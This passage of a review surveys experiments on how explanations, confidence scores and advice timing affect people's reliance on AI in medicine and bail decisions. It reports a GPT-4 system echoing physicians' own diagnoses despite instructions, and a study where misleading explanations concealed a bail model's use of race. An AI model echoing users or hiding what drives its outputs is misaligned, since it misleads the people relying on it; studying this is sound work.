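A written explanation added 4.8 points to the gain from seeing the prediction alone when the model was right (13.4 − 8.6), and 6.5 points to the loss when it was wrong (21.1 − 14.6). The gains and losses balance at a model accuracy of about 58%, by the break-even formula from Khanna's experiment (6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5)). Above that accuracy, lay people do better on average with the written explanation. The model in the dermatology experiment was right 83% of the time.

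If the model were right 58% of the time, people using it would still do about one point worse than they would without it, whether or not it came with a written explanation. The model would have to be right about 61% of the time with an explanation, or 63% without one, to improve on unaided judgement.

The average also doesn't show that the advice mainly prevented errors on harmless moles. Across the four displays, the model's help raised accuracy by 11.1 points on harmless moles but by only 0.5 on melanomas, and the melanoma gain could easily be chance. If the extra errors caused by written explanations counted double, the break-even accuracy would rise to 73%.

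These thresholds are rough because they are based on imprecise estimates and on the assumption that people would respond to each piece of advice the same way if the model made more mistakes.

### Physicians and medical students

The physicians had a much harder task. Without help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and the model's advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was largest, at 25.8 points, when they saw only the prediction and confidence score. It was 21.6 points with heat maps, 21.0 with similar images and 17.7 with written explanations.

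Zewe reports that clinicians did best without an explanation, but the 8.1-point gap between the best and worst displays could be due to chance. The ranking also changed when Xu and colleagues counted a case as correct if any of the three diagnoses was right. Heat maps then came first, with a gain of 48.8 points, ahead of the prediction alone at 45.0. Written explanations came last again, at 36.9.

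Written explanations may also have helped physicians recognize when they were likely to be wrong, which would let them refer those patients to a dermatologist. The correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 when they worked unaided.

Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy with any display, but this is weaker evidence than it looks for Xu and colleagues' conclusion that expertise protected them. Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time could not have lost much more than 11 or 12 points of accuracy by following wrong advice. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis would also have shown no loss.

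Because lay people and physicians did different tasks, Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the model more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of "deferential" participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians.

But the researchers called someone deferential if they solved none of the cases the model got wrong, which can also happen through ignorance. A physician who ignored the model and had an 11.5% chance of solving each case would fail both of two such cases 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885). The student comparison therefore supports the idea that expertise protects people, but it does not separate following the model from not knowing the answer. The same problem also affects the study's conclusion that the people who most need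 help are the most easily misled. Deferential lay people started with lower accuracy than the rest (65.8% compared with 72.5%), but the definition itself would produce some of that difference.

Other evidence shows that physicians sometimes give up right answers when a language model disagrees. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) analysed 736 answers that physicians gave with and without a model's help. Physicians adopted the model's answer in 64% of cases where only the model was right, but kept their own in just 65% of cases where only they were right.

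When the model's answer included a supporting citation, adoption of right advice rose from 34% to 77%, but resistance to wrong advice fell from 92% to 35%. Answers with citations may have concerned different kinds of cases, which could explain part of the change. The result is still worrying, because a citation is supposed to be the part of an explanation that a physician can check.

### Seeing the advice first

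According to the preprint's abstract, showing the advice before people had formed their own view made results worse for both lay people and physicians when the model was wrong, but the detailed results are less clear. Final accuracy was practically the same whether the advice came before or after people formed their own view. Seeing the advice first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 points, but this was not statistically significant. Among physicians the largest rise, 19 points, came with written explanations, but the supplement reports no significant difference between the orders there either. Both figures are also based on the flawed definition of deference.

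The published abstract, reproduced in Stanford's *All Publications*, is worded more cautiously, which fits the data better. It states that showing the model's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

### Step-by-step reasoning or a list of diagnoses

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), used a February 2024 version of GPT-4 to produce both the diagnosis and the explanation, whereas the dermatology experiments used a second model to justify a finished diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues recruited 101 American radiologists in November and December 2025. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans, giving 2,020 assessments.

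A control group of 24 radiologists worked without the model. The others saw a standard answer with little or no explanation, a differential diagnosis (a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each), or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The last two columns show how often the radiologist's final diagnosis matched the model's. The ranges reflect differences in this rate between correct and incorrect explanations.

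| Format | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over control | Match when model right | Match when model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Differential diagnosis (first on list) | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning did best and was the only format with a statistically significant gain over the control group. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. It may have helped compared with the differential diagnosis, but radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model about as often as those who saw the standard answer. So the experiment gives no sign that seeing the reasoning, rather than just an answer, reduced over-reliance.

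Part of the advantage came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when asked to reason step by step. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. The advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, where radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the differential diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this second comparison leaves out the cases where the format could have mattered most. Each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists, too few to establish how much of the benefit came from reading the reasoning.

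The poor result for the differential diagnosis is surprising, because physicians learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. The radiologists did not notice a difference and rated all the formats as about equally helpful. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so under-reliance also reduced accuracy on these 20 cases.

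### Trust in a model that uses tools

Some newer "agentic" systems also use tools while they reason. They can search medical guidelines, run clinical calculators and analyse parts of an image, and they show the physician each step. For *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), Yan, Fang and colleagues gave 315 cases in June 2025 to OpenAI's o3 with its tools, to o3 without them, and to GPT-4o, an older model that answered directly.

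In one case, a woman had a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. Without tools, o3 recommended adenosine, the usual treatment. With tools, it found a guideline warning against adenosine in patients with asthma and switched to verapamil, the correct answer. A physician could check that guideline, so it is better evidence than a fluent argument.

Three physicians compared the systems without knowing which was which. They judged the reasoning of o3 with tools more trustworthy in 265 of 315 cases (84%). In 119 of those 265, the main reason was that it cited literature or guidelines. They also ranked the three final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them, and put o3 with tools first in 154 cases, o3 without tools first in 101 and GPT-4o first in 60.

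Yan and colleagues report over-reliance of 23.9% for o3 with tools, meaning that physicians ranked 49 of its roughly 205 wrong answers first. With tools, o3 was right in only 34.9% of cases. A hospital would probably care more about how many of the answers physicians ranked first were wrong. This was 49 of 154 (32%) with tools and 67 of 101 (66%) without them.

These figures measure which answers the physicians preferred more than how far they relied on them. The physicians ranked three answers, so one had to come first even when all three were wrong, and the study counted that as over-reliance. If two answers were right, one had to come second or third, which the study counted as unjustified distrust. This probably explains much of the reported distrust of right answers from o3 without tools, which was 52.9%, compared with 4.6% for o3 with tools. The physicians gave no diagnoses of their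 own, so the study cannot show whether visible tools would have changed their decisions.

### What stronger models could change

Much stronger models have replaced GPT-4V, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o3, so the figures for the models' own accuracy are out of date, including the 34.9% for o3 with tools and the extra accuracy that GPT-4 gained from reasoning step by step. The physicians' view of the tools may not apply to newer models either. Yan and colleagues chose o3 partly because newer models such as GPT-5 hide many of the intermediate steps.

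A stronger model might detect errors in the diagnoses it has to explain, but this would help readers only if its instructions allowed it to point them out. GPT-4V's instructions did not allow this. Under the same instructions, a model that writes better could make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

Lay participants' willingness to accept a fluent reason, even a poor one, is a trait of readers, so it will probably persist with models newer than GPT-4V. If lay people kept responding as they did in 2024, and the image model were right 95% of the time, their accuracy would be about 4 points higher with a written explanation than with the prediction alone. Fewer people would see a wrong diagnosis, but the explanation would still make those who did more likely to believe it. Physicians may also become easier to mislead as models take on cases that physicians cannot solve themselves, because they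 would have less knowledge to check the reasons against.

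## Experiments on predicting reoffending, with lay people and judges

Experiments on predicting reoffending mostly use records of defendants released before trial, because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. The records show who later missed court or was arrested again. Researchers train a model on some of the records and turn others into short profiles.

Participants read the profiles and estimate each defendant's risk. Some also see the model's estimate, with or without an explanation.

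The researchers then score the forecasts against what happened, usually as 1 minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. A sensible forecast can score badly in a single case, so only averages over many defendants are informative.

### People who see the model still do worse than the model

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant estimated, for each of 25 defendants, the risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. The model used the defendant's age, type of offence, and past arrests, convictions and missed court dates. Its AUC of 0.67 is typical of the tools that courts use. Participants saw the same five facts, plus the defendant's race and gender.

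People scored 0.756 without the model and 0.786 with it, while the model alone scored 0.807. Seeing the model's estimates closed about 59% of the gap, but only 24% of the people who saw them outscored the model. The few participants who reported copying the model did best. More confident participants tended to score lower.

Later in 2019, Green and Chen tested whether presenting the model differently would improve people's forecasts (*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*). In their experiment, 1,156 people each made forecasts for 40 defendants. People scored 0.750 without the model and 0.774 with its estimate, while the model alone scored 0.803. Also showing one group which facts had pushed the estimate notably up or down made no detectable difference to their scores.

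Another group learned after each forecast what the defendant had done. Their average fell to 0.751, so feedback removed the benefit of the model. The feedback was always yes or no, and participants began to forecast in the same way. After the first case, they predicted a risk of exactly 0% almost twice as often, a forecast that earns nothing if the defendant reoffends.

The group that scored best (0.782) made their own forecasts before seeing the model's and could then revise them. Even their first forecasts were better than those of people who never saw the model's (0.772 against 0.750), probably because they had learned what a realistic risk looks like from the model's estimates for earlier defendants.

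About 32% of the 300 defendants in the experiment missed court or faced a new arrest, so a participant who answered 30% every time would have scored 0.781. That is higher than the average for people who saw the model's estimate, and almost equal to the best group's average. Participants would have needed to know the overall rate to choose that answer. But even the model scored only about 0.02 higher than this strategy, which left little room for an explanation to help.

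Combining human judgement with a model may not improve predictions much. Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, merged COMPAS scores with the lay predictions that Dressel and Farid had collected. The people and the tool judged defendants differently, but combining them did not significantly improve the predictions. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and again found that lay people did about as well as algorithms, but the algorithms did better on three other datasets. Researchers from the earlier study contested this result, according to Scientific American.

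If a person has only the information the model uses and weighs it less well, the best policy is to copy the model's predictions. By that standard, Green and Chen's participants relied on the model too little in every condition.

Green and Chen also report that participants did not rely more on the model when its forecasts were better. With the explanation, they relied on it less in those cases. This test was partly unfair, because whether a forecast counted as good depended on the outcome, and nobody could have foreseen which of two defendants with a 30% risk would reoffend. It is more worrying that participants in every condition were unable to judge the model's average accuracy after 40 cases.

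### Black and white defendants

Green and Chen left race out of their models, but participants still used the estimates differently for Black and white defendants. In the first experiment, they measured the model's influence on participants' forecasts, where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it. When the model's estimate was lower than participants' own forecasts, its influence was about 0.6 for both races. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. The model therefore raised forecasts by an average of 7.7 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.4 for white defendants. This difference was small, but it pushed consistently towards detention.

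Double counting seems to be part of the cause. The model had already raised its risk estimate for a defendant with many convictions, but participants tended to raise it again because of those same convictions. Black defendants in the data had more convictions on average, so this error affected them more. Race also independently affected how much participants raised their own predictions when the model's was higher.

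Green and Chen's second experiment included an explanation that listed convictions as a reason for a high score, partly to stop people counting them twice. On average, participants who saw it still adjusted the model's estimates upwards for Black defendants and downwards for white ones.

Making a forecast first worked better. These adjustments differed between Black and white defendants by 2.3 percentage points among people who saw only the model's estimate, and by 0.6 points among people who forecast first. Green and Chen also report a much larger drop in the racial gap in influence, from 0.38 to 0.07. That comparison is less reliable because they measured influence against each person's own first answer in the group that forecast first, and against other people's average answer in the other group.

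### Feature lists and counterfactuals compared

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a fuller comparison of explanations. They trained a model on records that the news organisation ProPublica had gathered for its 2016 investigation of COMPAS. The model used six facts: age, prior convictions, juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours, the type of offence, and whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour. Its AUC was 0.68. The researchers recruited 559 people on Mechanical Turk, who each rated the risk of 30 defendants from 0 to 10, giving 16,770 predictions. Participants saw one of six displays:

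- the defendant's profile alone
- the profile and the model's score
- the score and three "diverse" counterfactuals, which could change any of the six facts
- the score and three "selective" counterfactuals, which could change only age, prior convictions and the seriousness of the charge
- the score and a full SHAP list of the facts that raised or lowered it, in order of importance
- the score and a short SHAP list with only the strongest fact in each direction

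The model alone scored 0.80, and the reported gains imply that people who saw only the profile scored about 0.71. In the table, a gain of 1 would mean that people did as well as the model, and "Yes" marks a statistically significant result.

| Display | Prediction score | Gain | Perceived accuracy matched actual accuracy | Perceived fairness matched actual fairness | Better than score alone when the model was wrong |
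|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 0.76 | 0.56 | No | No | – |
| Diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 0.45 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.38 | No | No | No |
| Full SHAP list | 0.76 | 0.54 | No | Yes | No |
| Short SHAP list | 0.75 | 0.47 | No | No | No |

People forecast better with any display that included the score than with the profile alone, but adding an explanation to the score didn't improve their forecasts further. They still found most of the explanations moderately useful, though perceived usefulness had no detectable relationship with how well they forecast.

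The diverse counterfactuals probably helped people when the model was wrong by making them more willing to depart from its score. The same willingness would hurt when the model was right, which fits the lower overall gain. One participant noticed that the model would have given a defendant a lower score for having more juvenile misdemeanours, which is a good reason to doubt the model. Others stopped reading the counterfactuals because they involved unrelated crimes or "extreme age differences".

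The SHAP lists named facts that participants could already read in the profile, so they added no evidence about the defendant. Across 30 cases, however, full lists may show which facts tend to affect the model's scores. This could be why only the participants who saw them could judge the model's fairness, meaning how similar its false alarm rates were for Black and white defendants. Counterfactuals show how easily a score would flip, which may be a better clue to accuracy.

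The evidence for this division of labour is weak. Ibrahim and colleagues ran 15 tests of whether people could judge their own accuracy, the model's accuracy or its fairness, one for each combination of display and question. Only two gave positive results, and chance could easily have produced one of them.

The results on reliance were better than Green and Chen's. Participants who happened to see a more accurate run of predictions relied on the model more, whichever display they saw. This included people who saw the score without an explanation, so the effect can't be attributed to the explanations. Ibrahim and colleagues compared whole sets of 30 predictions, whereas Green and Chen compared single forecasts, where luck matters far more. Ibrahim and colleagues also left out the 17% of participants whose influence scores fell outside the range from 0 to 1.

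The racial pattern also reversed in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues. The model's influence on forecasts did not differ significantly between Black and white defendants, but when participants departed from its scores, they lowered them more for Black defendants. The difference was 0.15 points on the ten-point scale when participants saw only the score and 0.59 when they also saw diverse counterfactuals. One participant said they expected the algorithm to be racist and lowered its scores to compensate.

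Whether this compensation made the forecasts fairer depends on what is wrong with the data. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, a lower score may be closer to a Black person's true risk of offending, even though it predicts arrests less well. None of the explanations addressed this, because they described only how the model used the records, not how the records were created.

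### Judges and hypothetical defendants

The participants who complained about counterfactuals were lay people. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn’t happen, why would I change my decision?*, showed counterfactuals to eight sitting judges from two American states. All worked in districts that used the Public Safety Assessment, and they averaged 16 years on the bench. In video interviews of about an hour, the judges thought aloud while deciding what to do with invented defendants based on real cases.

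For each defendant, the judges first saw the charge, the nine PSA factors and a recommendation on a six-step scale, from release with few conditions to detention. After deciding, they saw which single changes to the defendant's record would have made the recommendation milder or stricter. For example, one fewer missed court date might have made it one step milder. They could then change their decision.

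The judges mistook the hypothetical changes for facts. When a counterfactual added a pending charge, one judge wanted to know what the charge was. Another did not know how to answer when the same defendant seemed to have both a better and a worse record than before. Once the interviewers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges returned to their original decisions and ignored the counterfactuals.

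This happened even though the first four judges had read a tutorial and answered comprehension questions. For the other four, the researchers added a live presentation with examples of how a judge might use the information. These judges could explain what a counterfactual was but still made the same mistake on the cases.

The misreading looks like a failure of the explanation. A court should not use a display that leads experienced judges to believe in convictions that do not exist, because a judge could jail someone on that basis. The sample was only eight judges, but all of them made the mistake. If only half of all judges were prone to it, eight randomly chosen judges would all make it about one time in 256. The sample wasn't random, however, and a clearer layout might have prevented the confusion.

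Disregarding the counterfactuals is easier to defend, because a judge has to decide about the person in court, whose record is fixed. Yacoby and colleagues suggest that judges disregard them partly because of their legal training. Lawyers often ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but not what would follow if the defendant had a different past. Training cannot be the whole reason, since one of Ibrahim's lay participants also objected that the counterfactuals did not explain the model's decision.

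If one small change would move the recommendation by several steps, the defendant is close to a cut-off and the recommendation deserves less weight. The judges mostly overlooked this useful information, though one said that such a jump would raise doubts about the tool. But judges could learn the same thing from a plain note that the defendant is one point below the next category, which would take only simple arithmetic because the PSA's formula is public.

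In the interviews, the judges also described how they used the PSA without explanations. They mostly looked at the charge and the individual risk factors before the scores, and several thought the tool was wrong about some kinds of case, such as domestic violence. Some nonetheless deferred to it, either for consistency or when the scores were very high or low. One had understood from training that judges should follow the recommendations so that researchers could evaluate the tool. People often misjudge what influences them, so these accounts are weak evidence of how much the PSA affects real decisions.

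### Professionals and lay people in Catalonia

*A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) directly compared the forecasts of professionals and lay people. The study used a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, the instrument Catalan prisons use to assess inmates. This version predicted violent reoffending from 23 facts with an AUC of 0.76, slightly better than the 0.72 of the original, whose weights experts had chosen by hand.

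The participants were 541 online workers and 68 people chosen for their background, including data scientists, criminology students and staff of the Catalan justice department, some of whom used RisCanvi at work. Everyone judged the same 11 cases, which the researchers had built by mixing the records of similar inmates. Most participants made a forecast, saw the model's and could then revise their own. A control group never saw the model's forecasts.

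The recruited group had an average AUC of 0.64 before seeing the model's forecasts and 0.71 after. The online workers generally started lower, at around 0.6, and also tended to improve. Even the professionals' revised forecasts had a lower AUC than the model's, which was 0.75 on these cases.

The specialists in criminology and prison work revised 37% of their forecasts, compared with about 26% for online workers and 13% for data scientists. Expertise did not make the specialists ignore the model, although some medical experiments suggest that experts rely too little on models. Familiarity with RisCanvi may have made the specialists more willing to use it. But afterwards, most groups wanted the computer to have a smaller role in such decisions than they had wanted before.

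The professionals' advantage is uncertain because it depends on so few cases. In an earlier round, the model's AUC on the chosen cases was only 0.61, and replacing two of them raised it to 0.75. That change of 0.14 is larger than any gap measured between the recruited group's initial forecasts and those of the online workers. A later group of 14 professionals' initial forecasts were also less accurate than the first group's. Nobody saw an explanation of the model's forecast, so the experiment cannot show whether professionals would use one better than lay people do.

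### Trust in a discriminatory bail model

In all these experiments, people decided how to use a model that somebody else had chosen. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether people would adopt one. They told 41 law students about a model for bail decisions that relied on race and gender, though most of the students didn't know this. Each student saw either the model's real rules or one of three explanations of the model, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

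Only 9.1% of the students who saw the model's real rules trusted it. The share was 70% among students whose explanation left out race and gender, and 88% among those whose explanation also cited past jail terms and missed court dates, which the model did not use. Among students whose explanation mentioned race and gender, it was 10%. Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

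Both misleading explanations matched the model's predictions for at least 97% of defendants. A court that tested only for this match would have approved them. The students reacted reasonably to what they saw, so teaching them to read explanations more carefully would not have solved the problem.

Explanations had a much larger effect here than on forecasts about individual defendants, probably because a model's rules can show whether it uses race but not whether a particular defendant will reoffend. Accurate explanations may therefore be more useful to the officials who choose or audit a tool than to the judge who receives its scores. However, the study measured only law students' stated willingness to adopt the model, not the decisions of officials who buy software for courts.

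### How far the results apply in court

The online participants had almost nothing at stake. In Green and Chen's second experiment, a participant who copied the model could expect to earn about six cents more than the average person who saw its estimate. Judges face public criticism if someone they release commits a serious crime, and this may push them towards detention whatever the model predicts.

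Judges may also give a model less weight than lay people do. Green and Chen cite a survey in which fewer than one in ten judges believed a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could. Racial disparities might also be larger in court, since a judge sees the defendant's face and hears their name, whereas the participants read only a single word giving the defendant's race.

The tasks were also short. Participants in the first experiment made 25 forecasts in about 20 minutes, so the results cannot show what happens after a judge has used a tool for a year. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) separates laboratory tasks from real deployments for a similar reason, and examines whether researchers measured how effects change with repeated use. In 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* described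 the first field experiment with a real judge. It noted that earlier studies of judges had used observational data or hypothetical cases.

The thin case files probably distort the results most. Green and Chen's participants saw only the model's inputs plus race and gender, so they had almost no legitimate grounds for overriding it. A judge may also know that a defendant missed court because of a hospital stay, or has since completed drug treatment. One of Yacoby's judges described using this kind of information to discount an old missed court date. An experiment that withholds it can show that lay people should usually copy the model, but not that judges should.

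## Experiments with confidence scores, timing and forced reflection

Besides explaining a prediction, a hospital or court can show a confidence score, warn physicians or judges about the model's weaknesses, delay its advice, or require them to decide before they see it. Researchers have tested whether these changes improve reliance on the model more than explanations do.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated, so that about 80% of the predictions marked 80% are correct. If only 60% of them are, a physician who believes the score will rely on the model too much. Even calibrated scores may not help anyone decide which predictions to reject. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and marks every case 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are the same for correct and incorrect predictions.

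Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested well-calibrated confidence scores on 72 online workers. The workers predicted whether people in census records earned more than $50,000 a year, then chose between their own prediction and the model's. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

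When participants couldn't see the model's confidence score, they switched to the model about equally often whatever its confidence. When they could see the score, they switched more often if it was over 80%, and about as often as before if it was lower. In a second experiment, a SHAP chart replaced the score and had no detectable effect on switching. That comparison had only nine people per group, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

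The confidence scores did not make people's final answers more accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and the model did better at every confidence level. Participants also struggled with the cases that were hard for the model.

A low confidence score is a good reason to override a model only if the person is more accurate than the model on such cases. Suppose the model is 60% confident, there are two possible answers, and the person and the model make mistakes independently. If the person is right on 65% of these cases, only the person will be right in 26% of them (0.65 × 0.4) and only the model in 21% (0.35 × 0.6), so the person should keep their own answer when the two disagree. If the person is right on only 55%, the figures are 22% and 27%, and they should switch to the model's answer even though its confidence is low. A radiologist who knows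 the patient's history may be more accurate than the model on such cases, but Zhang's participants were less accurate.

Experts can also agree with a wrong prediction even when they see its uncertainty score. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with a model's prediction and its uncertainty. Six predictions were wrong, and the experts agreed with them in 12 of 30 responses. The uncertainty score was misleadingly low for three of those six. Nobody judged the images without scores, so we cannot tell from this study whether the scores reduced agreement.

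The experts then saw which parts of each image had made the model uncertain. This tended to raise their confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. The effect on wrong predictions with low uncertainty was mixed. In four responses, experts became more confident in such a prediction because the model seemed uncertain about the same features they were. That is a poor reason for confidence, since an expert and a model can both be uncertain about the same feature and both be wrong.

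Explaining a model's uncertainty can still be useful when it shows what information to collect next. In an example from lung cancer screening, about half of the uncertainty about a 71-year-old man came from a yes/no entry for smoking. An oncologist replied that the model needed data on how much he smoked, which a physician could get by asking him.

People's confidence in their own answers also affects whether they accept an AI's. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants, apparently only about 27 judging by the reported statistics, answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Their accuracy reached 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% with the explanation, although they had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time. Each additional point of initial confidence cut the odds of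 adopting a conflicting answer by 42%. If the AI performed about as well as its stated record, much of this resistance was under-reliance.

### The case for "reliability metadata"

Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026), in *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, argue that physicians mainly need to know how far they can rely on a particular piece of advice, and that conventional explanations do not provide this information. They want models to display "reliability metadata" instead, including calibrated confidence scores, relevant reference cases, and out-of-distribution alerts, which warn that a case is unlike those the model learned from, such as a child's X-ray given to a model trained on adults. Pennsylvania's parole board had already received a similar reliability label with its forecasts.

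Zhang's results support showing the score, but the quality of the alerts depends heavily on how developers compute them. Wang and colleagues gave a model retinal scans showing diseases absent from its training data. Their method distinguished these scans from familiar ones with an AUC of 0.977. A common alternative, which compares the answers of several networks, had an AUC of 0.497, about the same as chance. Wang's method flagged scans of familiar diseases from the same outside collection almost as readily (0.961), so it may have been detecting a different scanner or clinic. A hospital would need to check that its alerts identify predictions that are likely to be wrong, or its physicians could learn to ignore the alerts.

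Reference cases are a kind of explanation. In Xu's dermatology experiments, showing lay people similar images that shared the predicted diagnosis increased their losses from wrong predictions as well as their gains from right ones. Showing similar cases with different diagnoses might work better, because it would reveal when a case was ambiguous.

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explanations against such criticism. One reason to keep them is that a physician who sees a score of 60% knows to be careful but not what to check. The smoking example suggests that the two approaches can be combined.

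### Telling people about the model's limits

A hospital could also describe a model's weaknesses before anyone uses it. Ventura and colleagues tested this in their preregistered skin-lesion study by giving participants one of five introductions before they rated the model's predictions. One group saw no example predictions. Three others saw confident examples, uncertain examples, or one of each. The fifth saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction for the same lesion.

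The warning did not make people more cautious. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust in individual predictions was 0.73 in the warned group and 0.67 in the group that saw no examples. People may have taken the disclosure as a sign of honesty, though the study did not test this. The examples may also explain much of the difference, because people who saw one of each without the warning had an average trust of 0.71, not significantly lower than the warned group.

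Trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which predictions were correct. They also made no diagnoses, so their ratings do not show whether the warning would have changed how much they relied on the model.

The content of the warning probably matters. Participants learned that the model was fragile, but not how to recognise the affected predictions. A warning that a model often misses cancers in dense breasts would be more useful, because a radiologist can see which patients it applies to.

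### Seeing the advice before or after deciding

People who see a model's answer first may stay too close to it, which is the main argument for having them decide first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The AI-first group of 27 saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary references such as PubMed, and then gave their answers to the AI. In both groups, the AI could also list where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and critique each diagnosis.

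The AI-first group scored 85% and the AI-second group 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's output, and the AI alone averaged 87%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher, a statistically significant difference. The trial therefore doesn't support the idea that physicians diagnose better when they decide before seeing the AI's output. The order also made almost no difference to final accuracy in the dermatology experiments.

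In the AI-second group, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI scored 87%, so copying much of its output would have produced a similar pattern, and these figures do not show that physicians were selective about which suggestions they accepted. Some of the improvement may also have come from looking at the case a second time.

When physicians decided first, their answers unexpectedly influenced the AI, even though it had instructions to disregard them. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases and found that the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician answered first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI could therefore appear to confirm a physician's wrong diagnosis. Developers could prevent this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer, and showing the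 physician that analysis only after they have answered.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) varied the timing and transparency of an AI's advice. Eight professional sleep scorers marked arousals (brief disturbances of sleep) in overnight recordings. They either saw the AI's suggested marks from the start or reviewed them after finishing their own. The opaque version showed only the suggestions, while the transparent version added confidence scores and the signals that had most influenced each suggestion.

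Whether the AI improved scoring depended on which annotations were treated as correct. Kraft and colleagues used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a scorer's marks that are correct with the share of real arousals that the scorer finds. Reviewing the AI's suggestions raised the scorers' average from 0.42 to 0.56 when they were compared with the annotations that trained the AI, but their average stayed at 0.57 when they were compared with a consensus of experts. With the AI, they found about 64 of the 76 consensus arousals instead of 51, but their false marks rose from about 56 to 90.

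Both standards are biased. Scorers who accept an AI's suggestions will move towards the annotations it learned from, even where those are wrong. The consensus favours unaided work because it came largely from the scorers' own unaided marks. The experts also agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance.

Kraft and colleagues report that transparent help was about 30% better than opaque help when scorers reviewed their own work. But this figure is based on the scorers' F1 divided by the AI's F1. The scorers' own F1 was 0.59 with transparent help and 0.52 with opaque help. When help was available from the start, their F1 was 0.54 with transparent help and 0.58 with opaque help. Each condition used a different patient's recording, so the patients, rather than the explanations, could have caused these differences.

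The drawbacks are clearer. Scoring and then reviewing took a median of 66 minutes with transparent help and 38 with opaque help. With help from the start, the medians were 36 and 18 minutes. Six of the eight scorers preferred to have help from the start. They also rated their trust in the transparent version at 8.8 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the opaque one. One scorer was convinced that the AI marked 95% of arousals correctly, and finished the reviews with 236 marks that were false by the consensus standard.

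### Forced reflection

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people seldom study each explanation and instead follow a general rule about whether to trust the AI. They borrowed a remedy from medicine, the cognitive forcing function, which interrupts a quick judgement at the moment of decision. A checklist or a compulsory pause before a diagnosis is an example. They tested three versions:

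- **Commit first:** people gave an answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could change their mind.
- **Wait:** people saw the suggestion and explanation only after 30 seconds.
- **Ask:** people saw the suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button.

The 199 participants, all online workers, looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. For comparison, some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a warning when its confidence was low. The warning made no detectable difference.

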